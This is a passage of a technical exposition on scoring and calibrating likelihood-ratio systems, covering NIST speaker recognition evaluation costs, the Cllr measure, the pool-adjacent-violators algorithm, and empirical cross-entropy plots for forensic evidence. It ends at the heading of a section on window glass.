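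Up to 2008, the prior was 0.01, a miss cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1. NIST (2008) also divided the detection cost by the lowest cost achievable without listening to the recordings. Always answering no costs 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and always answering yes costs 0.99, so the divisor is 0.1 and the normalised cost is m + 9.9f. Always answering no therefore scores 1, and a perfect system scores 0. The normalised cost is 1 minus the relative economic value used for weather forecasts.

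In 2010 NIST changed the prior to 0.001 and made the two errors equally costly, so the normalised cost became m + 999f. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent now added almost 1 to a system's score instead of 0.01, nearly as much as missing every same-speaker trial. NIST used the new settings for two of its nine tests, including the one that was compulsory for nearly all participants, and kept the old settings for the others.

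Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, note that many systems had lower false-alarm rates. A developer can lower the false-alarm rate just by requiring stronger evidence, which causes more misses, so the lower rates don't prove that the systems had become better at telling speakers apart. But Niko Brümmer, who helped to build several of the systems, credits the change to George Doddington's "crazy idea" in *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech* (2010), and writes that it showed developers their systems could do more than they had believed possible.

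In both years, systems had to submit a yes or no for every trial, because NIST considered choosing the threshold part of the research problem. Brümmer objects that this builds one prior and one pair of costs into the system. If a system was tuned for the old settings, its answers give little information about how it would do at the new ones.

### The effective prior

How big was the change in 2010? The prior fell to a tenth of its former value, but the relative cost of a miss fell to a tenth as well. To compare the settings, we can divide the detection cost by πM + (1 − π)F, which doesn't depend on the system. The result is

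π′ × m + (1 − π′) × f, where π′ = πM / (πM + (1 − π)F).

This is the plain error rate at a prior of π′, so π′ is the effective prior, at which both errors count equally. It is simplest in odds:

π′ / (1 − π′) = π / (1 − π) × M / F.

For the old settings, the effective odds are 1/99 × 10, or 0.101, so the effective prior is about 0.092. For the new settings, the effective prior is 0.001. The effective odds fell by a factor of about 100. A system should answer yes when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 divided by these odds, so the threshold rose from 9.9 to 999.

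Brümmer proves that the weighted sums over cost ratios that meteorologists use are enough for a thorough evaluation, even when users differ in their priors as well as their costs. A user with prior π and costs M and F multiplies the miss rate by πM and the false-alarm rate by (1 − π)F. A second user with a prior of 0.5, a miss cost of 2πM and a false-alarm cost of 2(1 − π)F has the same multipliers and should act at the same likelihood ratio. The two users therefore have the same average cost with any system. For example, NIST's old settings are equivalent to a prior of 0.5 with a cost of 0.2 for a miss and 1.98 for a false alarm.

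We can replace every user in any mixture this way, however much their priors differ. This leaves a mixture of costs at a single prior, and the average cost over that mixture is a proper scoring rule. Varying the prior therefore adds no new criteria, although it can make the existing ones easier to interpret.

The proof requires m and f to depend only on the likelihood ratio at which the user acts. This is the label-shift assumption, and it can fail. For example, NIST's latest tests never pair a man's voice with a woman's. If half the impostors at a bank are of the opposite sex to the customers they impersonate, and so are easy to reject, the bank's false-alarm rate will be lower than in the test, and no choice of prior will correct for the difference.

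### Plotting the error rate against the prior

To be useful at many priors, a system has to report something that doesn't depend on the prior, and the obvious choice is the likelihood ratio. Each user can multiply it by their own prior odds and decide accordingly. An evaluator can do the same at any number of priors with one set of outputs. Because the system no longer makes the decisions, the test measures how good its outputs are for making them.

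Brümmer plots the results against the prior log odds, ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is now the effective prior and both errors cost the same. A prior of 0.5 is at 0, a prior of 0.1 at −2.2 and a prior of 0.01 at −4.6. Someone who ignores the system and always gives the more likely answer has an error rate equal to the smaller of π and 1 − π. The height of the curve is the system's error rate divided by that one. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 therefore has a flat line at a height of 1. Wherever a system's curve is above that line, users would be better off ignoring the system.

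His example is a typical uncalibrated speaker detector, tested on about 100,000 trials. He treated its raw scores as if they were log likelihood ratios. The detector was useful at prior log odds above about −2, a prior of about 0.12. Below that, it was worse than using no detector. An evaluator who tested it only at a prior of 0.5 would have recommended it to everyone, including users it would harm. NIST's old operating point, at −2.3, was probably just inside the harmful range.

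A second curve makes such a plot more informative. To draw it, the evaluator uses the right answers to pick the best threshold at each prior. This curve cannot rise above 1, because the evaluator can always choose a threshold so extreme that the answer never changes. So if the first curve is above 1, the cause must be poor calibration, not poor discrimination. Brümmer used such plots to prepare for the 2010 evaluation and to analyse the results. He shows two components of systems from that year, one with the curves close together down to very low priors and the other with a wide gap between them.

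### An overconfident detector

The detector that is right 90 percent of the time can show how a system can be useful at some priors and harmful at others. Suppose it now compares pairs of recordings. A calibrated version reports its true likelihood ratios, 9 for a positive result and 1/9 for a negative one. An overconfident version discriminates equally well but reports 99 and 1/99.

With equal costs, a user should answer yes if the likelihood ratio is at least (1 − π)/π, which is 1 at a prior of 0.5. In every trial, the two versions give ratios on the same side of 1, so they lead to the same decisions and users err 10 percent of the time with either. No rescaling that keeps each ratio on the same side of 1 can change the error rate at this prior.

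At a prior of 0.02, a user needs a ratio of at least 49 to answer yes. The honest version never gives a ratio that high, so its user always answers no and is wrong in the 2 percent of cases where the speaker is the same. The overconfident version's user answers yes after every positive report, believing the probability of a match is 0.67 when it is really 0.16, and is wrong 10 percent of the time.

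| Prior | Prior log odds | Error rate without a detector | Error rate with the honest version | Error rate with the overconfident version | Overconfident version relative to no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.05 | −2.9 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.02 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.005 | −5.3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

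The detector does harm only at priors between 0.01 and 0.1 and, by symmetry, between 0.9 and 0.99. Just above 0.01, users make almost ten times as many errors as they would without it. Below 0.01, even a ratio of 99 is too small to change the decision, so the detector does no harm.

Neither of NIST's two operating points would have shown much of this. At the old one, the normalised cost is 1.00 for the honest version and 1.09 for the overconfident one. At the new one, both versions lead the user to answer no every time, so both have a normalised cost of 1.00. Moving the single test point by a factor of 100 would have skipped the range where most of the harm from overconfidence occurs.

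### Cllr: the area under the curve

A plot is awkward for ranking many systems, and developers who tune a system automatically need a single number to minimise. One such number is the area under the curve of the unnormalised error rate against the prior log odds x, which adds up the error rates over all priors.

Take a single same-speaker trial in which the system reports a ratio of L. The user accepts it if x is at least −ln L. At lower priors the user misses it, and the miss contributes π = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) to the error rate. Its total over all priors is

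∫(−∞→−ln L) eˣ/(1 + eˣ) dx = ln(1 + 1/L).

If the speakers are different, the user makes an error whenever x is at least −ln L, and the false alarm contributes 1 − π = 1/(1 + eˣ). This adds up to

∫(−ln L→∞) 1/(1 + eˣ) dx = ln(1 + L).

The whole area is the average of ln(1 + 1/L) over the same-speaker trials plus the average of ln(1 + L) over the different-speaker trials. For a system that always reports a ratio of 1, both averages are ln 2, so the area is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Dividing any system's area by 2 ln 2 gives a score called Cllr, short for the cost of the log-likelihood ratio. This score is 1 for the system that always reports a ratio of 1 and 0 for a perfect system.

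At a prior of 0.5, a ratio of L means a probability of q = L/(1 + L), so ln(1 + 1/L) is −ln q and ln(1 + L) is −ln(1 − q). These are the logarithmic penalties. The area is therefore twice the average logarithmic score at a prior of 0.5, with both kinds of trial counting equally, and Cllr is that average divided by ln 2. Summing over costs at a fixed base rate also led to the logarithmic score, as the equivalence of priors and costs would suggest. (Brümmer's thesis equates the area with the average score itself, having apparently lost a factor of two in a change of variable. Cllr is unaffected, because it is a ratio of two areas.)

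For the honest version of the 90 percent detector, the error rate is 0.1 between prior log odds of −ln 9 and ln 9, a width of 4.39, which contributes an area of 0.439. The two tails, where the user ignores the detector, add 2 ln(10/9), or 0.211, for a total of 0.650. For the overconfident version, the error rate is 0.1 from −ln 99 to ln 99, which contributes 0.919, and the tails add 0.020, for a total of 0.939. Dividing these totals by 1.386 gives a Cllr of 0.47 for the honest version and 0.68 for the overconfident one.

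So Cllr detects the overconfidence that both of NIST's operating points would largely have missed. But a Cllr of 0.68, though well below 1, doesn't show that the overconfident version is safe to use at every prior. Cllr adds up absolute error rates, which are small at extreme priors even for a bad system. At a prior of 0.5 the detector prevents 40 errors per 100 cases, while at 0.02 it causes only 8 extra, but the benefit at 0.5 doesn't help someone who uses the detector at 0.02.

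By the same arithmetic, Cllr provides limited information about searches for rare targets. Even for a detector that always reports a ratio of 1, priors below 0.01 contribute an area of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, which is 0.7 percent of the total. Two calibrated systems could therefore differ greatly at NIST's operating point of 0.001 and have almost the same Cllr. But large calibration errors can greatly increase Cllr, and a single same-speaker trial with a reported ratio of 0 makes it infinite, regardless of the other outputs.

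NIST listed Cllr as an additional measure in 2008 and 2010 but continued to rank systems by detection cost. Participants could choose whether to present their scores as likelihood ratios. Forensic scientists have also adopted Cllr.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

Many papers on speaker recognition report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where m and f are equal. It depends only on the order of the outputs, so it is 10 percent for both versions of the 90 percent detector. It doesn't measure calibration, but it does limit how badly a calibrated system can do.

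If m and f both equal some number e, then π × m + (1 − π) × f is also e, whatever the prior. A user who sticks to that threshold therefore errs at a rate of e at every prior. The outputs of a calibrated system lead each user to the best threshold for their own prior, which cannot be worse than this one. Nor can it be worse than always answering no, with an error rate of π, or always answering yes, with an error rate of 1 − π. A calibrated system's error rate is therefore at most

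min(e, π, 1 − π).

The calibrated 90 percent detector's error rate equals this limit at every prior. The overconfident version exceeds the limit at a prior of 0.02, where its error rate is 10 percent and the limit is 2 percent.

Adding up the limit over all priors also gives a ceiling for Cllr. For a calibrated system with an equal error rate of e, this ceiling is −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), which is 0.47 when e is 0.1. If someone reports an equal error rate of 10 percent and a Cllr of 0.68, a reader can tell without seeing the system's outputs that it is badly calibrated.

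An evaluator can measure how much of a score is due to calibration by replacing the outputs with the best values that keep their order. The calibration loss is the difference between the original score and the score with the new values. Brümmer finds these values with the 1955 "pool adjacent violators" algorithm, which sorts the trials by output and starts with each trial as its own group. If a group has a larger share of same-speaker trials than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until the share never falls as the outputs rise. Each group's new likelihood ratio is the fraction of all same-speaker trials in that group divided by the fraction of all different-speaker trials in it.

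For the overconfident detector, the positive reports form one group with 90 percent of the same-speaker trials and 10 percent of the different-speaker trials, so their new ratio is 90/10 = 9. The calibration loss is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21, and the remaining 0.47 comes from the detector's limited discrimination.

Brümmer proves that the same relabelling is best for every proper scoring rule and, in the form of likelihood ratios, for every prior. This result depends on the method being free to give each group its own value. If the evaluator allows only simpler adjustments, such as multiplying all the log-likelihood ratios by one number and adding another, the best adjustment depends on which thresholds count most. Developers normally use the simpler kind, so they have to decide which thresholds matter most.

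The algorithm also uses the correct answers, which no developer has in advance. If the highest outputs all happen to come from same-speaker trials, it gives them an infinite ratio. In a small test, the relabelled score is therefore better than any developer could have achieved, which makes the calibration loss look too large.

### The rule of 30

Testing at extreme priors takes the most data, because the errors that matter most there are very rare. Under Doddington's "rule of 30", an evaluator needs at least 30 errors to be 90 percent confident that the observed error rate is within 30 percent of the true rate.

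The rule follows from the statistics of rare events. If a test produces n errors, the standard deviation of the estimated error rate is about 1/√n of its value. Ninety percent of a normal distribution is within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.645/√n falls to 0.3 when n is about 30. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but tests usually pair each recording with many others, so one unusual voice can cause many errors. In practice, 30 errors are probably too few.

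Suppose false alarms add 0.1 to a system's normalised cost. Under NIST's old settings, that means a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, so an evaluator can expect 30 false alarms from 3,000 different-speaker trials. Under the 2010 settings, it means a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the evaluator needs 300,000 trials to expect the same 30 false alarms. Brümmer writes that preparing for the new operating point took up to a few million trials.

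More trials don't solve the problem of wrong labels. If one in every 10,000 trials labelled different-speaker is really a same-speaker pair, a perfect system would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Brümmer reports that scarce data and inaccurate labels both caused serious difficulties for NIST and the participants in 2010.

One team in that evaluation tested the rule on its own systems. According to the *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*, the team calibrated each system and then compared its actual cost with the lowest possible cost at priors from 50 percent down to 0.001 percent. Calibration generally failed at low priors where the best threshold produced fewer than 30 false alarms, probably because calibrating a system also requires errors to learn from. Brümmer's later plots mark the prior at which the count drops below 30, so readers know how far to trust the curve.

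A system that never reports large ratios creates a different problem. If the prior is low enough, the user answers no every time and the normalised cost is exactly 1, as it is for both versions of the 90 percent detector at a prior of 0.001. This result is correct for those trials, but it doesn't show whether the system's strongest outputs can be trusted, because none was strong enough to change the user's answer.

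### How much should extreme priors count?

Brümmer compares the logarithmic score, which weights error rates equally at every prior log odds, with the Brier score and the score that underlies boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. When calculated at a prior of 0.5, all three are sums of the same error rates with different weights. The Brier score's weight at a prior of 0.001 is only 0.4 percent of its weight at 0.5, while the boosting score's weight is 16 times as large at 0.001 as at 0.5.

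The table shows the scores of the two versions of the detector, each divided by the score of a detector that always reports a ratio of 1.

| Score | Weight at each prior log odds, up to a constant | Honest version | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | π(1 − π) | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Logarithmic (Cllr) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Boosting | 1/√(π(1 − π)) | 0.60 | 1.09 |

The overconfidence hardly matters under the Brier score, but under the boosting score it makes the detector worse than having no detector. All three scores are strictly proper, so each gives a better result to the version that isn't overconfident. They differ in how heavily they penalize the overconfident version because they give different weights to the priors at which overconfidence does harm.

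Brümmer rejects the Brier score because its penalties have an upper limit. If a system is certain of its answer, its user will act on it however harmful an error would be, so he thinks the penalty for being wrong should be unlimited. He also thinks it unwise to put too much weight on extreme priors, where errors are too scarce for their rates to be measured reliably. Within a family of symmetric scores that includes all three, the logarithmic score puts the least weight on extreme priors while keeping the penalties unlimited.

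This is a good argument for a default, and Brümmer recommends the weighting only when there is no good reason to choose another. The argument doesn't depend on who the users are. Half of the weight in Cllr is on effective priors above 0.5, although both of NIST's operating points were below 0.1. An evaluator who believes that NIST chose realistic applications has a good reason to choose other weights.

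### NIST's current operating points

*Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest evaluation in the series, which took place in 2024. Its rules are closer to Brümmer's approach. Systems must submit the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for every trial, and NIST makes the decisions. NIST (2024) uses two priors, 0.01 and 0.005, with equal costs. These give likelihood-ratio thresholds of 99 and 199, and normalised costs of m + 99f and m + 199f. The main score is the average of the two normalised costs.

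NIST also divides the voice trials into eight groups, according to the speaker's sex, whether both recordings come from the same kind of source (telephone or video), and whether they are in the same language. It applies the same two thresholds to every group and averages the results. Suppose a system reports ratios that are too high when the two recordings are in the same language and too low when the languages differ. These errors might cancel in the pooled data, but both worsen the score when the groups are evaluated separately. The calibration therefore has to hold within each group, although still only near the two thresholds.

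Those thresholds differ by a factor of two, or 0.7 on the axis of Brümmer's plot, which runs from −10 to 0 for the 2010 systems. A detector's score can depend heavily on their exact position. If a ratio equal to the threshold counts as a yes, the overconfident detector's positive reports of 99 just reach the first threshold, and its normalised cost there is 0.1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10. The reports fall short of the second threshold, where the cost is 1. The average is therefore 5.5, compared with 1 for the honest version. If the overconfident detector had reported 95 instead of 99, it would also have scored 1, but at a prior of 0.02 it would still have made five times as many errors as no detector.

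Other organisers test less than this. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker recognition challenge, defines its secondary measure as the detection cost at a prior of 0.01 with equal costs, using whichever threshold gives the lowest cost. Both versions of the 90 percent detector would score 0.01, the cost of always answering no. The measure works for comparing how well systems discriminate at that prior. But someone who installs a system has to set the threshold before knowing the answers, which requires accurate likelihood ratios.

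## The 2012 speaker evaluation: calibrating for the thresholds that matter

Most speaker recognition systems give each pair of recordings a raw score, which is higher if the voices seem more alike but isn't an accurate likelihood ratio. A separate calibration step converts the score into a likelihood ratio. Developers fit this step to old recordings by minimising a proper score, and they have to choose which proper score to use. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) tested whether that choice matters.

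In NIST's 2012 evaluation, as in 2024, systems reported log-likelihood ratios and NIST made the decisions, with equal costs and two priors. NIST (2012) set these priors at 0.01 and 0.001, so the likelihood ratio had to reach 99 or 999 for a yes (4.60 or 6.91 as natural logarithms). The main measure was the average of the two normalised costs, m + 99f and m + 999f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. NIST kept the prior of 0.001 from 2010 and added 0.01 to make the measure more stable and to reward good calibration over a wider range.

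### One straight line for every threshold

The calibration in the experiment was a straight line,

ℓ = A × s + B,

where s is the raw score and ℓ the log-likelihood ratio. A stretches or compresses the scale and B shifts it. The developer picks a training prior π and looks for the A and B that minimise

π × (average penalty in same-speaker trials) + (1 − π) × (average penalty in different-speaker trials).

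The penalties apply to the probability that Bayes' rule gives from ℓ and π. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, this is logistic regression, the standard method in speaker recognition.

If some straight line gave the correct log-likelihood ratio for every raw score, all strictly proper scoring rules would lead to that line, given enough data. Usually no such line exists, so the choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose the correct log-likelihood ratios for raw scores of 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 4 and 6. The line ℓ = 4s − 4 is right for the first two but gives 8 for the third, so a user with a threshold of 6.91 wrongly answers yes. The line ℓ = 2s is right for the last two but gives 2 for the first. That misleads only users with thresholds between 0 and 2, and NIST's measure includes none of them.

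Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) point out in *The BOSARIS Toolkit* that a developer would need only the shift for a single threshold. By choosing both A and B, the developer can in principle fit a line that suits two thresholds exactly. But NIST's measure jumps when a trial crosses one of the thresholds and is otherwise flat, while standard fitting algorithms need a measure that changes smoothly. Brümmer and Doddington therefore looked for smooth scores with most of their weight near the two thresholds.

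### A family of threshold weights

They took a family of scores with two adjustable numbers, α and β. For a user who acts when the log-odds of the event reach t, the weight is proportional to

σ(t)^α × σ(−t)^β, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The threshold c is the probability whose log-odds are t, so σ(t) = c and the weight is c^α × (1 − c)^β. A larger α reduces the weight of low thresholds, and a larger β reduces the weight of high ones.

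The formula assumes that a miss costs 1/c and a false alarm 1/(1 − c). With the costs used for weather forecasts, the same score weights each threshold c by c^(α−2) × (1 − c)^(β−2). With α = β = 2 this weight is constant, which gives the Brier score. With α = β = 1 it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives the logarithmic score. The score behind boosting has α = β = ½. The experiment also included α = 2 with β = 1, which gives the 1/(1 − c) weight from the weather example, where timely protection saves everyone the same amount.

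The training prior determines where these weights fall on the scale of likelihood ratios. At a prior of 0.5, a user who acts at a probability of 0.5 needs a likelihood ratio of 1, but at a prior of 0.001 the same user needs 999. Writing τ for the log-odds of the training prior, and now using t for the threshold on the log-likelihood ratio, we can simplify the paper's formula for the weight to

σ(t + τ)^α × σ(−t − τ)^(β−1) × σ(−t), up to a constant.

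The table shows the weight at NIST's two thresholds, relative to its value at a likelihood ratio of 1. At such high thresholds, the weight multiplies a cost almost exactly equal to NIST's normalised cost.

| Score (α, β) | Prior 0.5, ratio of 99 | Prior 0.5, ratio of 999 | Prior 0.001, ratio of 99 | Prior 0.001, ratio of 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting (½, ½) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Logarithmic (1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.004 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
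| Asymmetric (2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.008 | 163 | 500 |
| Brier (2, 2) | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 148 | 250 |

The Brier score puts almost no weight on NIST's thresholds at a training prior of 0.5, but concentrates its weight on them at 0.001. The logarithmic score's weight shifts only half as far and spreads out, so that every threshold between 1 and 999 has a similar weight. The boosting score's relative weights don't change, because with α = β = ½ a change in τ multiplies every weight by the same amount.

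The logarithmic score covers a wide range of thresholds, which is a disadvantage if nobody uses the low ones. Most different-speaker trials have such low scores that any user NIST had in mind would reject them, yet they strongly influence Cllr, the logarithmic measure of likelihood ratios. NIST therefore also described a version of Cllr that counts only trials scoring above the level at which the system would miss 10 percent of same-speaker trials. Doddington had already found in 2012 that ignoring low scores could make logistic regression work better for users who need few false alarms.

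### The experiment

Brümmer and Doddington used the raw scores of one recogniser from a joint entry by three organisations. They fitted separate lines for men and women to about 120 million scores from 2,019 speakers in NIST's tests from 2004 to 2010. They then applied the lines to about 80 million trials from the 2012 evaluation and calculated NIST's measure. They repeated this for different scores and training priors.

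Both scores with α = 2 reached a lower cost than logistic regression, and their cost stayed low over a wider range of training priors. The wider range is useful because a developer has to choose the training prior before seeing the test results.

The boosting score did very badly, with a cost of 0.65, compared with 1 for a system that always answers no. Brümmer and Doddington blame its sensitivity to outliers. If a system reports a likelihood ratio of 1/10,000 for two recordings of the same person, the boosting penalty at a prior of 0.5 is 100 times as large as for a ratio of 1, compared with about 13 times under the logarithmic score and 4 times under the Brier score. A few such trials can therefore pull the whole line towards them.

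Brümmer had earlier argued for the logarithmic score, but only as a default. The Brier score's success here doesn't contradict that argument, because the developers knew the thresholds in advance and could move the score's weight to them.

To see what the straight lines got wrong, Brümmer and Doddington compared their log-likelihood ratios with the best possible ones for the 2012 trials. The comparison gave curves, which stretching or shifting can't straighten. Logistic regression came closer to the ideal at low thresholds, while the Brier score came closer at NIST's thresholds.

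### Pool adjacent violators, step by step

The ideal values came from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the relabelling method described earlier. The table shows how it works on six forecasts, sorted by stated probability. Each forecast starts with a value of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
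| Start (the outcomes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the second merge | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Case 2 has a higher value than case 3, which is the wrong order, so the algorithm puts the two in a group with a value of 1/2. That value is higher than case 4's, so case 4 joins the group and the value falls to 1/3, the fraction of the three cases in which the event happened. No neighbours are now in the wrong order, so the algorithm stops.

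Ayer and colleagues (1955) showed that this solution is best for the logarithmic score. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove this for all proper scores for yes-or-no events, apart from some irregular ones. Earlier proofs covered only convex penalties, which exclude the cost of a decision at a single threshold because that cost jumps at the threshold.

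Suppose the score is smooth, all cases in a group receive the same value x, and the event happens in a fraction r of them. As with a single forecast, the slope of their average penalty is the threshold weight times the error, w(x) × (x − r). Moving x towards r therefore never increases the penalty, so r is the best single value for the group.

Suppose the left of two neighbouring groups has the higher fraction. To keep the original order, its value cannot exceed the right group's. If the values differ, we can raise the left one, lower the right one or do both until they meet, without moving either away from its group's fraction. The groups should therefore share a value, and the best one is the fraction in the merged group. The rest of the proof shows that splitting a merged group later never helps.

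The argument depends only on the direction of each change, which is the same for every weight function, so one set of values is best for all the scores.

The best likelihood ratios are also the same for every prior. Changing the prior multiplies the odds in every group by the same factor, so it never changes which of two groups has the higher fraction, and the algorithm makes the same merges.

All this holds only for the cases used in the fit. In the example, cases 5 and 6 receive a probability of 1 only because the event happened in both, which doesn't justify certainty about new cases. Brümmer and Doddington's ideal values likewise depended on the correct answers for 2012, but the straight lines did not.

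### Calibration loss

The calibration loss is the difference between the original score and the score with the algorithm's values. For the six forecasts, this gives:

| Score | Original | Relabelled | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.187 | 0.111 | 0.076 |
| Logarithmic | 0.533 | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The new values are the same in both rows, but the size of the loss depends on the threshold weight and can be zero for a particular user. A user with a threshold of 0.2 acts on cases 2 to 6 whether or not the evaluator relabels them. With a threshold of 0.5, the original probabilities lead to two wrong decisions and the new ones to one. So a large calibration loss doesn't show that a given user is worse off unless the score's weight is near that user's threshold.

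*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* applies the same method to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and proves that the calibration loss is never negative. The ECMWF ensemble had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the uninformed forecaster's 0.244. Its calibration loss was 0.066, so relabelling would have reduced its score to 0.200. Because that is better than the uninformed forecaster's score, the ensemble did contain useful information about rain, even though its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

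Ferrer and Ramos recommend this measure to developers who need to know how much a further calibration step would help. A real correction may achieve less, because it cannot use the outcomes being predicted. At Niamey, a statistically corrected version of the ensemble scored 0.232, so the correction achieved only about half the improvement that the calibration loss suggested.

### More flexible calibration

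Developers can also use the algorithm to calibrate a system for new trials, by fitting it to old trials and interpolating between the fitted values. Brümmer and Doddington tried this with their 120 million old scores. The cost in the 2012 evaluation was almost the same as with the best straight lines, but they didn't have to choose a scoring rule or a training prior.

Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014), in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, examined a wider range of priors, using the male speakers' scores from the same recogniser. They fitted a line by logistic regression at each of three training priors, 0.0007, 0.5 and 0.92. Each line calibrated the scores well near its own training prior but less well at others. Pool adjacent violators gave very good calibration everywhere except at the lowest priors, where there were probably too few false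 alarms to learn from.

They also tried smooth curves, derived by fitting a distribution to the raw scores of each class. The curves stayed accurate over a wider range than the lines, again without the need to choose weights. But at the lowest priors, a distribution with three adjustable numbers per class did worse than one with two, while one with four did best. The three-number distribution has to be symmetric, and Brümmer and colleagues suspect that fitting it to lopsided data exaggerated how common extreme scores are.

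Pool adjacent violators had done less well on smaller data sets. In 2011 Brümmer and de Villiers wrote that a fitted line usually did better on new data. Their development set for the 2010 evaluation had about 8 million trials, while the later experiment had 120 million. This difference in size may explain the different results.

Scores with concentrated weights carry a similar risk. Brümmer and Doddington warn that the advantage of α = 2 may not hold for small calibration sets, other recognisers or applications with other thresholds. When a score concentrates on a few thresholds, the fit depends mainly on the trials near them, so chance features of those trials can distort it. The logarithmic score uses a wider range of trials, which gives some protection. That protection matters more when developers use these scores to train a whole recogniser, which has far more than two numbers to adjust.

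## Forensic evidence: when the expert must not choose the prior

The developers in the 2012 speaker evaluation could calibrate their systems for two thresholds because NIST had announced them. Forensic scientists rarely know the thresholds in advance. When they compare glass fragments from a suspect's jacket with a broken window, a judge or jury will combine their result with other evidence, such as an alibi. The scientists may not know of that evidence, and weighing it isn't their job, so they can't know what prior the judge or jury will apply.

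### The expert's part and the court's

Bayes' rule lets the expert and the court divide the work. The expert reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the measurements are if the fragments came from the broken window than if they came from another one. The court forms prior odds from the rest of the evidence, multiplies them by the expert's ratio and makes the decision. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) describes this division of roles and reports that likelihood ratios are widely accepted in most of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and to some degree in the United States, where they have met criticism. The guideline of ENFSI, the European network of forensic science institutes, applies them to every forensic discipline.

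In an example from Nautsch, Ramos Castro and colleagues (2016), in *Making decisions with biometric systems*, a prior of 1 percent and a ratio of 1,000 give a posterior probability of 91 percent. Whether that is enough depends on the costs. Ramos, Franco-Pedroso and colleagues (2018), in *Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers*, suggest for illustration that wrongly linking the glass to the window is 100 times as bad as wrongly failing to. The threshold is then 100/101, or 99 percent. A court with a prior of 1 percent would need a ratio of at least 9,900, and one with a prior of 50 percent would need only 100. (Even then it would have decided only where the glass came from, which is not the same as guilt.)

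An expert who declares a positive identification has in effect chosen a prior and a threshold. In *Likelihood Ratio Calibration in a Transparent and Testable Forensic Speaker Recognition Framework*, Ramos-Castro, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and Ortega-Garcia (2006) object that this usurps the judge's role.

Experts who leave the prior to the court can still mislead it by overstating the likelihood ratio. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026), most examiners said that one pair of faces gave "strong support" for the two being the same person. On ENFSI's scale, that phrase stands for ratios from 10,000 to 1,000,000, but the calculated ratio was about 27. With a prior of 1 percent, a ratio of 27 leads to a probability of 21 percent, while a ratio of 10,000 leads to just over 99 percent, which would pass the threshold above.

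### Empirical cross-entropy plots

Because the prior belongs to the court, an evaluator has to test the ratios at many priors. Ramos, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *Information-theoretical assessment of the performance of likelihood ratio computation methods*, recommend a plot of empirical cross-entropy (ECE) for this purpose. The evaluator starts with comparisons for which the right answer is known, picks a prior π, turns each reported ratio L into a posterior probability and applies the logarithmic score. With O for the prior odds π/(1 − π), the result is

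ECE = π × (average of log₂(1 + 1/(L × O)) over same-source comparisons) + (1 − π) × (average of log₂(1 + L × O) over different-source comparisons).

The evaluator repeats this for a range of priors and plots ECE against the base-10 logarithm of the prior odds. A prior of 0.5 is at 0 and a prior of 0.01 is at about −2. ECE is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. At a prior of 0.5, ECE equals Cllr, the score derived earlier for speaker recognition.

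The plot has three curves. The first is for the reported ratios, and the second is for the same ratios after recalibration by pool adjacent violators. The gap between these two is the calibration loss. The third is for a method that always reports a ratio of 1, which leaves the prior unchanged. Wherever the first curve is above the third, the reported ratios are on average worse than no evidence.

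The table gives these values for the overconfident version of the 90 percent detector, which reports ratios of 99 and 1/99 when the correct ones are 9 and 1/9.

| Prior | Ratio of 1 | Reported ratios | Recalibrated ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The curves cross at a prior of about 0.07. Below that, and by symmetry above 0.93, the reported ratios do more harm than good.

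This differs from the earlier plot of error rates with equal costs, in which the same detector did no harm at a prior of 0.005, because the logarithmic score also covers people with other cost ratios. At that prior, a positive report leads to a stated probability of 0.33 when the correct one is 0.043. Someone with equal costs wouldn't act on either, but anyone whose threshold is between the two would act by mistake.

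### A test on window glass

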